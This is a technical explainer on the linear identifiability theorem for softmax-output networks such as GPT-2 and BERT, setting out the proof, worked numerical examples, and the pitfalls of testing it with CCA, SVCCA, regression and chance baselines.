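# Testing linear identifiability with CCA, CKA and model stitching

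## What the linear identifiability theorem predicts

Linear identifiability is a property of a large class of neural networks that includes most language models. A network's representation of an input is the vector it computes just before its final linear layer. If two networks in this class assign the same probability to every possible output for every input, then one network's representations equal the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs. The matrix can rotate, stretch or shear the space of representations, but it cannot bend it.

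In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions, so that enough data determine the parameters. Neural networks are far from identifiable in this sense. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) studied the identifiability of the functions that a network computes, rather than of its parameters, and proved a positive result.

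The linear identifiability theorem concerns networks with exactly equal outputs, but researchers test its prediction on trained networks, typically two that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The most direct test is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which searches two representations for matching linear directions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two representations arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and model stitching feeds one network's representation through a fitted map into the remaining layers of another.

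All of these tests compare networks with each other. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical identifiability, which is agreement across training runs, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches hidden variables that generated the data. Roeder, Metz and Kingma's theorem is about agreement across runs, so two networks could pass every test of it even if the representation they share corresponds to nothing in particular in the world.

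### The model family

A model in this family consists of two functions. The function f turns an input x into a vector of M numbers, the representation f(x), which many papers call the embedding. The function g assigns a vector of M numbers to each possible output y, and g(y) is the unembedding of y. The inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, is the logit of y. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

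p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all candidate outputs y′.

In this model family, p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)). The family restricts only how f and g are combined at the end, so f can be a transformer with a hundred layers.

Next-token language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. In these models, x is the text so far, y is the next token, and g(y) is the row of the final weight matrix for that token. BERT, which fills in masked tokens, also belongs to the family. In contrastive learning, the model picks the right item from among distractors. Contrastive predictive coding, for example, predicts which image patch belongs with the patches already seen. Here g is a neural network, and the candidates change from one training example to the next, so Roeder and colleagues treat the candidate set as random. An ordinary image classifier also fits the formula,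 with the weights of the last layer as unembeddings, but the theorem covers it only if it has more classes than its representation has dimensions.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same width M and the same set of outputs, and that p(y|x) = p′(y|x) for every input x and output y. If the unembeddings are also varied enough to satisfy a diversity condition, which the proof will make precise, then there is an invertible M × M matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every x.

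The proof is short. Pick any two outputs, a and b, and divide their probabilities. Within one model the normalizing sum is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, and equality of the two models' ratios becomes

exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)) = exp(f′(x)·g′(a)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(b)).

Taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

This is one linear equation between the two representations of x. A vector of M numbers needs M such equations. So fix a pivot output y₀ and choose M others, y₁ to y_M. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(y₁) − g(y₀), …, g(y_M) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. The M equations together read

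Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L is invertible, multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. If L′ is also invertible, so is A. The diversity condition requires that there exist M differences for which both L and L′ are invertible.

The argument doesn't depend on how f and f′ work internally, so both may be highly nonlinear functions of the input. They are linearly related to each other because each logit is a linear function of the representation, and the same M outputs define these functions for every x.

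The unembeddings have to compensate for A. Substituting f = A f′ back into the logarithmic equation, and assuming that the vectors f′(x) span all M dimensions, one gets

g(y) − g(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If A stretches a direction of the representation, the inverse transpose shrinks the unembeddings to match. Roeder and colleagues state a linear relation for the unembeddings themselves, which is too strong. Adding one fixed vector to every g(y) shifts all the logits of an input by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same, but this shift is generally not a linear map. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the relation for differences between unembeddings, as above. Anyone comparing the unembeddings of two models should therefore subtract a pivot or the mean first.

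The converse also holds, because A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the inner product, so *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) states the theorem as "if and only if". The paper also shows that A does not depend on which pivot and which M outputs one picks, provided L is invertible. One can therefore compute the predicted map from the final weight matrices of two networks without running either on any data. The probabilities of trained networks match only roughly, so different choices of outputs will give somewhat different matrices. The spread among these matrices indicates how far the pair is from the theorem's premise.

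### A worked example

Let M = 2, with three possible outputs whose unembeddings are g(y₀) = (0, 0), g(y₁) = (1, 0) and g(y₂) = (0, 1). An input x with representation f(x) = (1, 2) has logits 0, 1 and 2, and the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Now let A be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The other model's representation is f′(x) = A⁻¹ f(x) = (−0.5, 2). Multiplying the first model's unembeddings by Aᵀ gives g′(y₀) = (0, 0), g′(y₁) = (2, 1) and g′(y₂) = (0, 1). The logits for y₀, y₁ and y₂ are therefore 0, −0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 1, and 2. These equal the first model's logits, so no experiment on the outputs could distinguish the two models.

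Applying the proof to these numbers recovers A. L is the identity matrix, since its columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and L′ has columns (2, 1) and (0, 1). So L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ equals L′ᵀ, whose rows are (2, 1) and (0, 1).

Suppose another input z has f(z) = (1, 0). In the unprimed model, the angle between the representations of x and z is about 63 degrees. In the primed model, the representation of z is (0.5, 0), and the angle is about 104 degrees. One might call x and z similar in one model and dissimilar in the other, even though the two models behave identically on both inputs.

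### What a test must respect

The theorem applies only to the layer whose output enters the final linear map. Deriving L from the logits requires the logits to be inner products of that output with the unembeddings. This derivation doesn't work for earlier layers because they affect the logits only through further nonlinear processing. For those layers, Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker, approximate result under additional assumptions.

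The theorem requires both models to have the same width and the same outputs. They can have different architectures and, as Nielsen and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, any number of hidden layers. For unequal widths, Marconato and colleagues prove a generalization that relates only the parts of each representation that affect the logits, after projection onto subspaces of equal dimension. For example, a model of width 3 whose unembedding differences all lie in a plane can produce exactly the same probabilities as a model of width 2. The linear relation then holds within the plane, and the wider model's remaining coordinate can be any function of the input. Their result still requires a shared vocabulary, but for language models with different tokenizers they conjecture a version restricted to the tokens that both models have.

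Diversity requires at least M + 1 outputs, because the differences among K unembedding vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. Language models usually have far more than that. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. Given enough outputs, Roeder and colleagues consider the rest of the condition mild, because randomly initialized unembeddings have linearly dependent differences with probability zero. But a classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional representation has unembedding differences that span at most nine dimensions, so the outputs don't constrain the other 503. Two such classifiers may still agree in those dimensions, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

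A large vocabulary does not guarantee that a network meets the diversity condition. A theorem about classifiers in *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that hidden variables determine the label probabilities through a softmax. If the network is at least as wide as the number of dimensions of these variables that the labels depend on, every optimal representation is a linear function of the hidden variables plus a remainder, possibly nonlinear, that does not affect the final layer's output. It follows that a network wider than its task requires fails the diversity condition at the optimum, however many outputs it has. Either some directions do not affect the final layer's output, or the network's representations do not fill the space.

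In a network that is too narrow, the best representation is generically nonlinear in the hidden variables. Zhou and Klindt checked this with eight relevant dimensions and encoders of width 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, using three distributions of the hidden variables and ten seeds for each setting. Below width 8, a nonlinear encoder came closer to the true label probabilities than a linear one, while from width 8 upward both matched them almost exactly. The nonlinearity in narrow networks is a failure of structural identifiability, but the representations of two narrow networks with identical output probabilities and enough diversity would still be linear functions of each other, no matter how much both distort the hidden variables.

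Of the theorem's premises, equality of the output distributions is the easiest to mistake for something weaker. Two models can have equal accuracy without having linearly related representations. If we keep the unembeddings g of the worked example but multiply f(x) by its own squared length, all logits for an input are multiplied by the same positive factor. The most probable output never changes, so the two models have the same accuracy on any dataset. For f(x) = (1, 2), the new representation is (5, 10), the logits are 0, 5 and 10, and the probability of y₂ rises from 0.67 to above 0.99. The new representation is a cubic function of the old one, and no matrix relates the two across all inputs. Even nearly equal distributions are not enough, since Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' distributions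 can be arbitrarily close by the usual measure while their representations are far from linearly related.

### Biases and centered data

Many classifiers add a bias b(y) to each logit, so that the logit is f(x)·g(y) + b(y). The proof survives with one change. If β and β′ are the vectors of bias differences for the chosen outputs in the two models, the M equations become Lᵀ f(x) + β = L′ᵀ f′(x) + β′, and solving for f(x) gives

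f(x) = A f′(x) + c, with c = L⁻ᵀ(β′ − β).

For models with biases, the theorem predicts an affine relation, which is the same linear map A as before plus a constant vector.

Most tests start by centering the data, subtracting from each representation its average over the test inputs. The average of f is A times the average of f′, plus c, so centering removes c and leaves a purely linear relation between the centered vectors. A test on centered data therefore checks for an affine relation, which is slightly weaker than what the theorem predicts for models without biases, where c must be zero. If one representation were a copy of the other with 5 added to every coordinate, the two would match perfectly on such a test. To check for a purely linear relation, one can fit A to the uncentered vectors without a constant term and see whether the fit gets worse.

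Centering also affects the diversity condition. Suppose M = 2 and every representation has 1 as its first coordinate. The vectors can still span the plane, but after centering the first coordinate is zero everywhere, which leaves nothing to compare in that coordinate. Nielsen and colleagues rule this out in the 2025 paper by requiring that the differences f(x) − f(x₀) from a pivot input span all M dimensions. This is the version of the condition to check for tests on centered data.

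### Covariance, principal components and invariance

The tests also rely on the covariance matrix Σ of a representation and its principal components. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, which measure how much each coordinate spreads around its average. The other entries are the covariances of pairs of coordinates, which measure how far the two rise and fall together. The principal components are perpendicular directions in representation space. The first is the direction along which the data have the greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

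Nelson and colleagues prove that the diversity condition holds for the unembeddings exactly when they have positive variance in every direction, with outputs sampled as they occur in the data. In practice, the size of the smallest variance also matters. If the unembeddings vary very little in some direction, L is close to singular, and inverting it magnifies small differences between the models' logits into large differences between their representations. When L is badly conditioned, Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other outputs, which helps if the original choice was unlucky but not if the unembeddings as a whole barely vary in some direction.

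Principal components, unlike output probabilities, depend on the coordinates. If f = A f′, the covariance matrices satisfy Σ = A Σ′ Aᵀ. Suppose that in the worked example the two coordinates of f′ are uncorrelated over some dataset and each has variance 1. Then f′ has the same variance in every direction, while Σ = A Aᵀ has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and the leading principal component of f carries 87 percent of the total variance. A comparison that gives most weight to high-variance directions could rate these two representations as quite different, although they are equivalent under the theorem.

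A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to one of the representations leaves the score unchanged. Some measures are invariant to rotations and uniform scaling, but not to stretching one direction relative to another. Nielsen and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that a similarity measure for this model family should ignore exactly the transformations that leave the output distribution unchanged. The theorem identifies these as the invertible linear maps, with the unembeddings adjusted to match. CCA has this invariance, so it serves as the direct test.

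### From equal distributions to trained networks

Under ideal conditions, training alone would satisfy the theorem's premise. Marconato and colleagues note that two models must represent the same distribution if both maximize the likelihood of the data and have the capacity to represent the true distribution. They also explain that real language models lack this capacity, because their width is fixed in advance and limits which distributions they can express, and because a softmax gives every sequence some positive probability, even though many token sequences never occur in human text.

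Nelson and colleagues replace the assumption that the model contains the true distribution with a weaker one, that there is a unique best approximation to it and that training finds this approximation on unlimited data. However, their argument for uniqueness treats the unembeddings as fixed. Training learns these too, and two runs might in principle learn different unembeddings that fit the data equally well.

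Real training runs also use finite data and stop early. Nielsen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that independently trained models will "almost never" have exactly equal distributions, even if they learn from the same dataset. When the distributions differ, the theorem by itself predicts nothing about the models, so experiments are needed to measure how close to linear the relation between their representations is.

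## Measuring a linear relation with canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely linear combinations of one set of variables can match linear combinations of another. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) traces the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use it to compare the representations of deep networks. Given two networks run on the same inputs, CCA measures how close one network's representation is to being an invertible linear function of the other's.

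### The procedure

Suppose that both networks have width M. The test then has five steps.

1. Choose n inputs that neither network saw in training, with n many times larger than M.
2. Run both networks on these inputs and store the representations as the rows of two n × M matrices, X for f and Y for f′. Row i must belong to the same input in both.
3. Center both matrices, column by column.
4. Whiten each matrix, which means replacing its M columns by M linear combinations of them that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Multiplying X by Σ_X^(−1/2), the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, does this.
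5. Compute the M × M matrix K of covariances between the whitened columns of X and those of Y. Its singular values, which lie between 0 and 1, are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ ρ_M.

To see why the last step works, take any weights w for the columns of X and v for those of Y. The correlation between the combinations Xw and Yv is

wᵀ Σ_XY v / (√(wᵀ Σ_X w) · √(vᵀ Σ_Y v)),

where Σ_XY holds the covariances between the columns of X and those of Y. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, substitute w = Σ_X^(−1/2) a and v = Σ_Y^(−1/2) b. The expression becomes aᵀKb divided by the lengths of a and b, with K = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2). Its maximum is the largest singular value of K. Each later singular value is the highest correlation still available to combinations that are uncorrelated with all the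 earlier ones.

The inputs should be new to both networks because the theorem's premise concerns every input, and networks can have similar outputs on their training data but not elsewhere. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after shuffling the labels at random. All five memorized the same wrong labels, so their softmax outputs were nearly identical on the training images, but the outputs differed on test images. Roeder and colleagues computed their correlations on a subset of the training data, so their networks could also be similar there but differ on new inputs.

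Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so it magnifies rounding errors in directions that barely vary. A 16-bit floating-point number near 1,000 is accurate only to about half a unit, which may be larger than all the variation in a low-variance direction. Storing the representations with 32 bits is therefore safer. One can also avoid the inverse square roots, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) do in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They factor each centered matrix as X = Q_X R_X, where the columns of Q_X are perpendicular and have length 1, and take the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which are the same canonical correlations.

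### Why invertible linear maps leave the result unchanged

Each column of X is a vector in n-dimensional space, and the M columns together span a subspace. The canonical correlations between two such matrices are the cosines of the principal angles between their subspaces. Multiplying X on the right by an invertible matrix B produces M new columns that span the same subspace, so the canonical correlations don't change.

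The algebra is short. The matrix P_X = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace of X, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the squared canonical correlations are eigenvalues of P_X P_Y. Replacing X by XB gives

XB(BᵀXᵀXB)⁻¹BᵀXᵀ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

because B and its inverse cancel. The projection is the same as before, and so are the correlations.

If f(x) = A f′(x) for every input, then X = YAᵀ, so the two subspaces coincide and all M correlations equal 1. Conversely, if all M correlations equal 1 on a sample much larger than M, then every column of X is an exact linear combination of the columns of Y, and the coefficients make up the matrix A. CCA is therefore the direct test, because it gives its highest possible score exactly when the relation that the theorem predicts holds, up to the constant that centering removes.

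*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups of transformations that researchers have wanted similarity measures to be invariant to, from permutations of the neurons to affine maps. CCA on centered data is invariant to all six.

### A case worked by hand

Let M = 2, and suppose that only four inputs exist, all equally frequent. The two networks represent them as follows.

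| Input | f′(x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3.4, 1.4) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0.6, −1.4) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2.2, −0.2) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1.8, 0.2) |

Every coordinate has mean zero, so the data are centered. The two coordinates of f′ have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so f′ is already white. For f, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). Half the difference between its two coordinates is 1, 1, −1, −1, which has variance 1. The second coordinate, 1.4, −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, also has variance 1, and the two lists are uncorrelated, so together they are a whitened version of f. Any other whitened version differs from this one only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect singular values.

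The first whitened coordinate of f has covariance 1 with the first coordinate of f′ and 0 with the second. The second whitened coordinate of f has covariances 0 and 0.6 with those same coordinates. So K is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.6, which are the canonical correlations.

The numbers came from a nonlinear relation. If s and t are the coordinates of f′, the second whitened coordinate of f is 0.6t + 0.8st. The product st accounts for 64 percent of that coordinate's variance, and no linear function of s and t can reproduce it. The remaining 36 percent is the square of the canonical correlation, 0.6.

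### The mean, the minimum and the full list

Most studies reduce the list to its average, the mean CCA, which is 0.8 in the example. Very different lists can have the same average. With M = 768, the mean CCA is 0.9 if slight noise lowers every correlation to 0.9, but also if about 691 directions match perfectly and the other 77 don't match at all. The theorem's prediction holds approximately everywhere in the first case, but fails completely in a tenth of the space in the second.

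The mean of the squared correlations, which Kornblith and colleagues also use, helps distinguish these cases. It is 0.81 in the first and 0.90 in the second. Subtracting the square of the mean CCA from it gives the variance of the correlations. A plot of all M correlations in descending order is better still and requires no extra computation.

Since the theorem predicts that every correlation is 1, the smallest correlation is the strictest summary. It is also the most fragile, because a single direction containing only rounding error brings it close to zero. If the two networks have different widths, the number of correlations equals the smaller width, so even if all of them are 1, they do not measure the wider network's remaining directions.

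### Agreement by chance

CCA finds the linear combinations of columns that correlate most strongly, so with enough columns it will find strong correlations even between unrelated data. After centering, the n entries of each column of X sum to zero, so the column lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the columns of Y are unrelated to it and the data are Gaussian, they span a randomly oriented subspace of M dimensions. The fraction of the X column's squared length that falls inside this subspace is its squared correlation with the best-matching combination of Y's columns, and this fraction averages M/(n − 1). The mean squared canonical correlation is the average of this fraction over the M whitened columns of X, so its expected value is also M/(n − 1).

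*Inferring independent sets of Gaussian variables after thresholding correlations* (2022) gives the exact distribution of the squared correlation for a single column, which is a Beta distribution with parameters M/2 and (n − M − 1)/2. Its mean is M/(n − 1), which is 0.38 for M = 768 dimensions and n = 2,000 inputs.

The largest correlations are much higher. If M and n are both large, the histogram of all the squared correlations between unrelated data takes a fixed shape, known as Wachter's law after a result of 1980. For equal widths and c = M/n below one half, the formulas in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review give the density

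√(x(λ − x)) / (2πc · x(1 − x)) for x between 0 and λ, where λ = 4c(1 − c).

The largest squared correlation is therefore close to 4c(1 − c). For 768 dimensions and 2,000 inputs this is 0.95, so the best-matching pair of directions in two unrelated representations has a correlation of about 0.97. Integrating √x against the density gives an expected mean CCA of (sin 2φ − 2φ cos 2φ)/(π sin²φ), where sin²φ = c.

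Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate the law by simulating 500 samples of 100 variables and 150 others independent of them. All the true correlations are zero, but under the law squared sample correlations can reach about 0.75, and the simulated histogram follows it closely. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states the law for independent entries of any distribution with slightly more than four finite moments, so the data need not be Gaussian.

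For M = 768, chance alone produces approximately these values:

| Inputs n | Mean squared correlation | Mean CCA | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A mean CCA of 0.6 is therefore almost no evidence of a linear relation if it was computed from 2,000 inputs, but substantial evidence if it was computed from 50,000. Readers need to know both M and n to interpret the score.

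In the first row, 537 of the 768 correlations are exactly 1. Two subspaces of dimension M inside a space of n − 1 dimensions must overlap in at least 2M − (n − 1) dimensions, so perfect correlations appear whenever n is at most 2M, whatever the data. The case worked by hand had M = 2 and n = 4, which makes one perfect correlation unavoidable. That correlation was informative only because the four inputs were the only ones that existed, and it would not have been evidence of a linear relation if they had been a sample from a larger set.

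Morcos and colleagues describe Bartlett's significance test for how many of the correlations exceed what chance would produce, but they did not adopt it because it is slow to compute. Passing the test would also be weak evidence for the theorem, which predicts correlations of 1, because with 50,000 inputs even a correlation of 0.3 is clearly above chance.

### When the width reaches the number of inputs

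As n shrinks toward M, the chance level rises to 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure invariant to invertible linear maps has this problem.

Let X and Y be n × M matrices with M at least n, each with n linearly independent rows, and let s be any measure for which s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) whenever A is invertible. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The proof constructs a matrix that turns X into Y. Add M − n rows to X that are linearly independent and perpendicular to its existing rows, which makes a square invertible matrix X̂. Extend Y to Ŷ in the same way and set A = X̂⁻¹Ŷ. This A is invertible, and X̂A = Ŷ. The first n rows of that equation read XA = Y, so

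s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Choosing Z = X shows that Y scores as high against X as X does against itself. With so few inputs, an invertible linear map can send any set of linearly independent points to any other, so a linear relation between the two representations always exists and finding one isn't evidence of anything. For centered data, this happens even with one more input, at n = M + 1, because the centered rows sum to zero and the others therefore determine the last row.

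Kornblith and colleagues take this as a reason to give up linear invariance. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images, and they find it odd that comparing networks should require more data than training them. They add that gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, which a linearly invariant measure ignores. These are good reasons if one wants a general measure of how similar two networks are, but the theorem makes no prediction about scale. The last layer of a language model also has far fewer dimensions than there are text inputs available, so in practice one can meet the data requirement by using more inputs.

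### Fitting on one half and scoring on the other

Linear regression offers a check that does not reward chance agreement. Fit a matrix B that predicts X from Y by least squares, and compute the fraction of the variance of X that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If one computes R² on the inputs used for the fit, chance inflates it exactly as it inflates CCA. So one fits B, along with the column averages, on one half of the inputs and computes R² on the other half. These inputs are then new in two senses, since neither the networks nor the regression has used them.

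For unrelated Gaussian data of width M, a linear regression fitted on m inputs has an average held-out R² of about −M/(m − M − 2), or −3.3 when M = 768 and m = 1,000. The score is negative because the regression fits accidental patterns, which make its predictions on new inputs worse than guessing the mean. A high held-out R² therefore can't come from overfitting.

A low R² on new inputs can result from fitting the linear map on too few inputs. Suppose a linear map explains 90 percent of the variance and the rest is independent noise. Fitting the map on 1,000 inputs gives an expected R² of about 0.98 on those inputs and 0.57 on new ones. With 10,000 inputs, the values are about 0.91 and 0.89. The true value lies between the two scores, and a wide gap between them means the sample is too small.

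One should run the regression in both directions, because only high scores in both support an invertible map. If f is a linear function of f′ but the matrix is not invertible, f′ predicts f perfectly, while a regression from f cannot recover the direction in f′ that the matrix removed.

The regression R² is not invariant to linear maps of the variable it predicts. In the case worked by hand, predicting f from f′ gives an R² of 0.79, and predicting f′ from f gives 0.68. If an invertible map stretches the perfectly matching direction of f tenfold and leaves the other whitened direction alone, the first R² rises to 0.997, although the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.6. R² rises because the imperfectly matching direction now accounts for a tiny share of f's total variance.

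Whitening the target before the fit removes this dependence. Kornblith and colleagues show that the R² for a whitened target equals the mean squared canonical correlation when the fit and the score use the same inputs. In the example, f′ was already white, and 0.68 is the mean of the squared canonical correlations, 1 and 0.36. Computing the whitening matrix on the first half of the inputs and scoring on the second gives a held-out counterpart of CCA. This score weights every direction equally, and chance correlations don't inflate it.

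### Tokens from one text are not independent samples

The chance levels above assume that the inputs are independent draws. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that one can relax this assumption only slightly. It usually fails for language models, because they compute one representation for each token and neighboring tokens share nearly all of their context.

Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. If all tokens in a sentence had the same representation, this sample would be equivalent to only 3,000 inputs, and the chance level of the mean squared correlation for a width of 768 would be 0.26. If the tokens were independent, it would be 0.01. The chance level for real text is somewhere in between, and the token count alone isn't enough to determine it.

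Taking one token from each text avoids the problem but requires running the networks on many more texts. Alternatively, one can estimate the chance level from the data by cutting all texts to the same length, keeping each text's tokens in order, and pairing the first network's representations of one text with the second network's representations of a different text. Any correlation that remains does not depend on the two networks having read the same words. For the held-out regression, all tokens from a text should go in the same half of the split. Otherwise a token in the scoring half may have its immediate neighbor in the fitting half, and the score will be too high.

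### Projection-weighted CCA

Mean CCA counts a direction that carries almost no variance as heavily as the most important one. Morcos and colleagues consider this a flaw, since networks often perform well with only part of a layer's dimensions, and propose a weighted average instead. Let h_i be the i-th canonical combination of the columns of X, scaled to length 1, and let z_j be the j-th column of X. The weight of ρ_i is

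α_i = Σ_j |h_i·z_j|,

and the score is Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i. A combination that accounts for much of the original representation thus receives a large weight.

They tested the weighted score on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 samples. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions carried a signal that both data sets shared, up to a rotation, and the rest carried weaker independent noise. Mean CCA fell as the share of signal dimensions fell, while the weighted score stayed nearly constant. The weighted score is therefore better for checking whether two networks share their main content, but it can hide a failure in a test of the theorem, because most of the dimensions in the noisiest of these data sets have no linear counterpart.

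The weights also depend on the coordinates. In the worked case, stretching the matching direction tenfold raises the projection-weighted score from 0.80 to 0.96. Kornblith and colleagues point out that even a rotation can change the score. They also show that squaring the correlations and replacing the absolute values with squares turns the formula into the regression R². Like R², the projection-weighted score is asymmetric, since its weights come from only one of the two representations. Both scores equal 1 for an exactly linear pair, because a weighted average of ones is 1 whatever the weights, so the dependence on coordinates matters only for pairs that are not exactly linear.

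### What SVCCA costs the test

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes low-variance directions before applying CCA. Raghu and colleagues keep only the leading principal components of each representation, typically enough to explain 99 percent of the variance. They argue that many low-variance directions in trained networks are mostly noise. They also argue that if a representation has 200 directions and shares 50 of them with another network, plain CCA cannot distinguish the case where the remaining 150 are noise from the case where they are useful directions that the other network lacks.

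Raghu and colleagues describe the SVCCA cut-off as a share of the variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up singular values, while variance is proportional to their squares. If a representation has ten directions with singular value 10 and ninety with 0.1, a threshold of 99 percent keeps 10 directions when one adds up the squares and 90 when one adds up the singular values. An SVCCA score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of directions kept.

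Truncating from 768 components to 64 lowers chance agreement for 2,000 inputs from 0.38 to 0.03. Roeder and colleagues chose SVCCA partly because noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations. Using more inputs or a held-out score would also reduce chance agreement, without discarding any components.

SVCCA discards low-variance directions, but the theorem covers all M directions, and the low-variance ones are the most likely to disagree between two networks because even a small error can obscure them. If two networks match in their 50 leading components and in none of the other 718, SVCCA with 50 components gives a perfect score. Yet a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 can affect the logits as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 if the unembeddings are a hundred times longer in that direction. The theorem exempts only directions that do not affect the output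 probabilities, and the variance of f alone is not enough to identify them.

SVCCA can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a low score to an exactly linear pair. Let f′ have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and let f be the same representation with the first coordinate divided by 10 and the second multiplied by 10, so that its variances are 1 and 100. One principal component explains 99 percent of the variance in each network, but it is the first coordinate in f′ and the second in f. These are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives 0 where mean CCA gives 1.

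Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to a linear map only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. Raghu and colleagues encountered a mild case of this problem when they compared batch normalization layers, which shift and rescale each neuron, with the layers just before them. The relation is affine, so CCA on all directions would give exactly 1. SVCCA gave slightly less than 1, which they attribute to the rescaling changing which directions make up 99 percent of the variance.

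An SVCCA score at one cut-off is therefore evidence about the leading components only. Scores at several cut-offs are more informative, particularly if the largest cut-off keeps every direction. Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models using 16, 64, 256 and 768 components, where 768 is the full width of only the smallest model.

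## Canonical correlations found between separately trained models

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on networks ranging from a classifier with two-dimensional representations to the language model GPT-2. They say in the published version of their paper that they computed the correlations on held-out inputs, but in the preprint they described these inputs only as a subset of the training data. If the published description is right, the worry about comparing networks on memorized inputs does not apply.

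### A simulation built to satisfy the theorem

In the first experiment, the theorem's assumptions hold by design. The inputs are random points in a plane divided into 18 wedges that meet at the origin, and each point's class is the wedge it falls in. The representation has two dimensions, so the diversity condition requires only three classes. To make the task harder, Roeder and colleagues appended 20 coordinates of noise to each input.

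To make sure that the networks could represent the correct answer, the researchers first trained a network on the 18 slices and used its predictions as the labels for the experiment itself. Two new networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights learned these labels. Their mean CCA reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps, and a plot of one network's first aligned coordinate against the other's is close to a straight line.

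Chance cannot explain this result, because unrelated two-dimensional representations of 1,000 inputs would have a mean squared correlation of only 0.002. But the experiment covers a single pair of networks on an easy problem. Telling 18 slices apart requires both dimensions, so the networks' representations cannot differ much in any direction without affecting their outputs. Representations with hundreds of dimensions may have many directions in which differences have little effect.

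Roeder and colleagues also trained two small language models with two-dimensional representations on the Billion Word dataset. They used regression to fit a matrix that maps one model's representations to the other's, then plotted the mapped representations on top of the second model's. The two sets of points nearly coincide. Two dimensions are far too few to predict English well, so both models must be far from the true distribution of words. The linear relation therefore doesn't seem to require accurate models, which agrees with the theorem.

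### Contrastive coding on CIFAR-10

The next experiment used contrastive predictive coding with 64-dimensional representations. A network received a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to identify the patch from the bottom half of the same photograph. The wrong answers were patches from the other images in a batch of 256, so each batch contained more than the 65 candidates that the diversity condition requires.

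Roeder and colleagues compared pairs of networks at several points in training, with datasets of different sizes, and with 64 to 8,192 units per hidden layer. The correlations rose with training, dataset size and layer width. For dataset size and layer width, they averaged over five pairs of networks at each setting and found the increase in both f and the unembedding function g.

The experiments varied the width of the hidden layers, but the representation always had 64 dimensions. Every pair therefore met the theorem's requirement that the two representations have equal width. If the number of test inputs was also constant, the chance level was the same at every setting; for 1,000 inputs, it would be a mean CCA of about 0.22. Chance agreement can't make a curve slope upward, though it can raise the whole curve.

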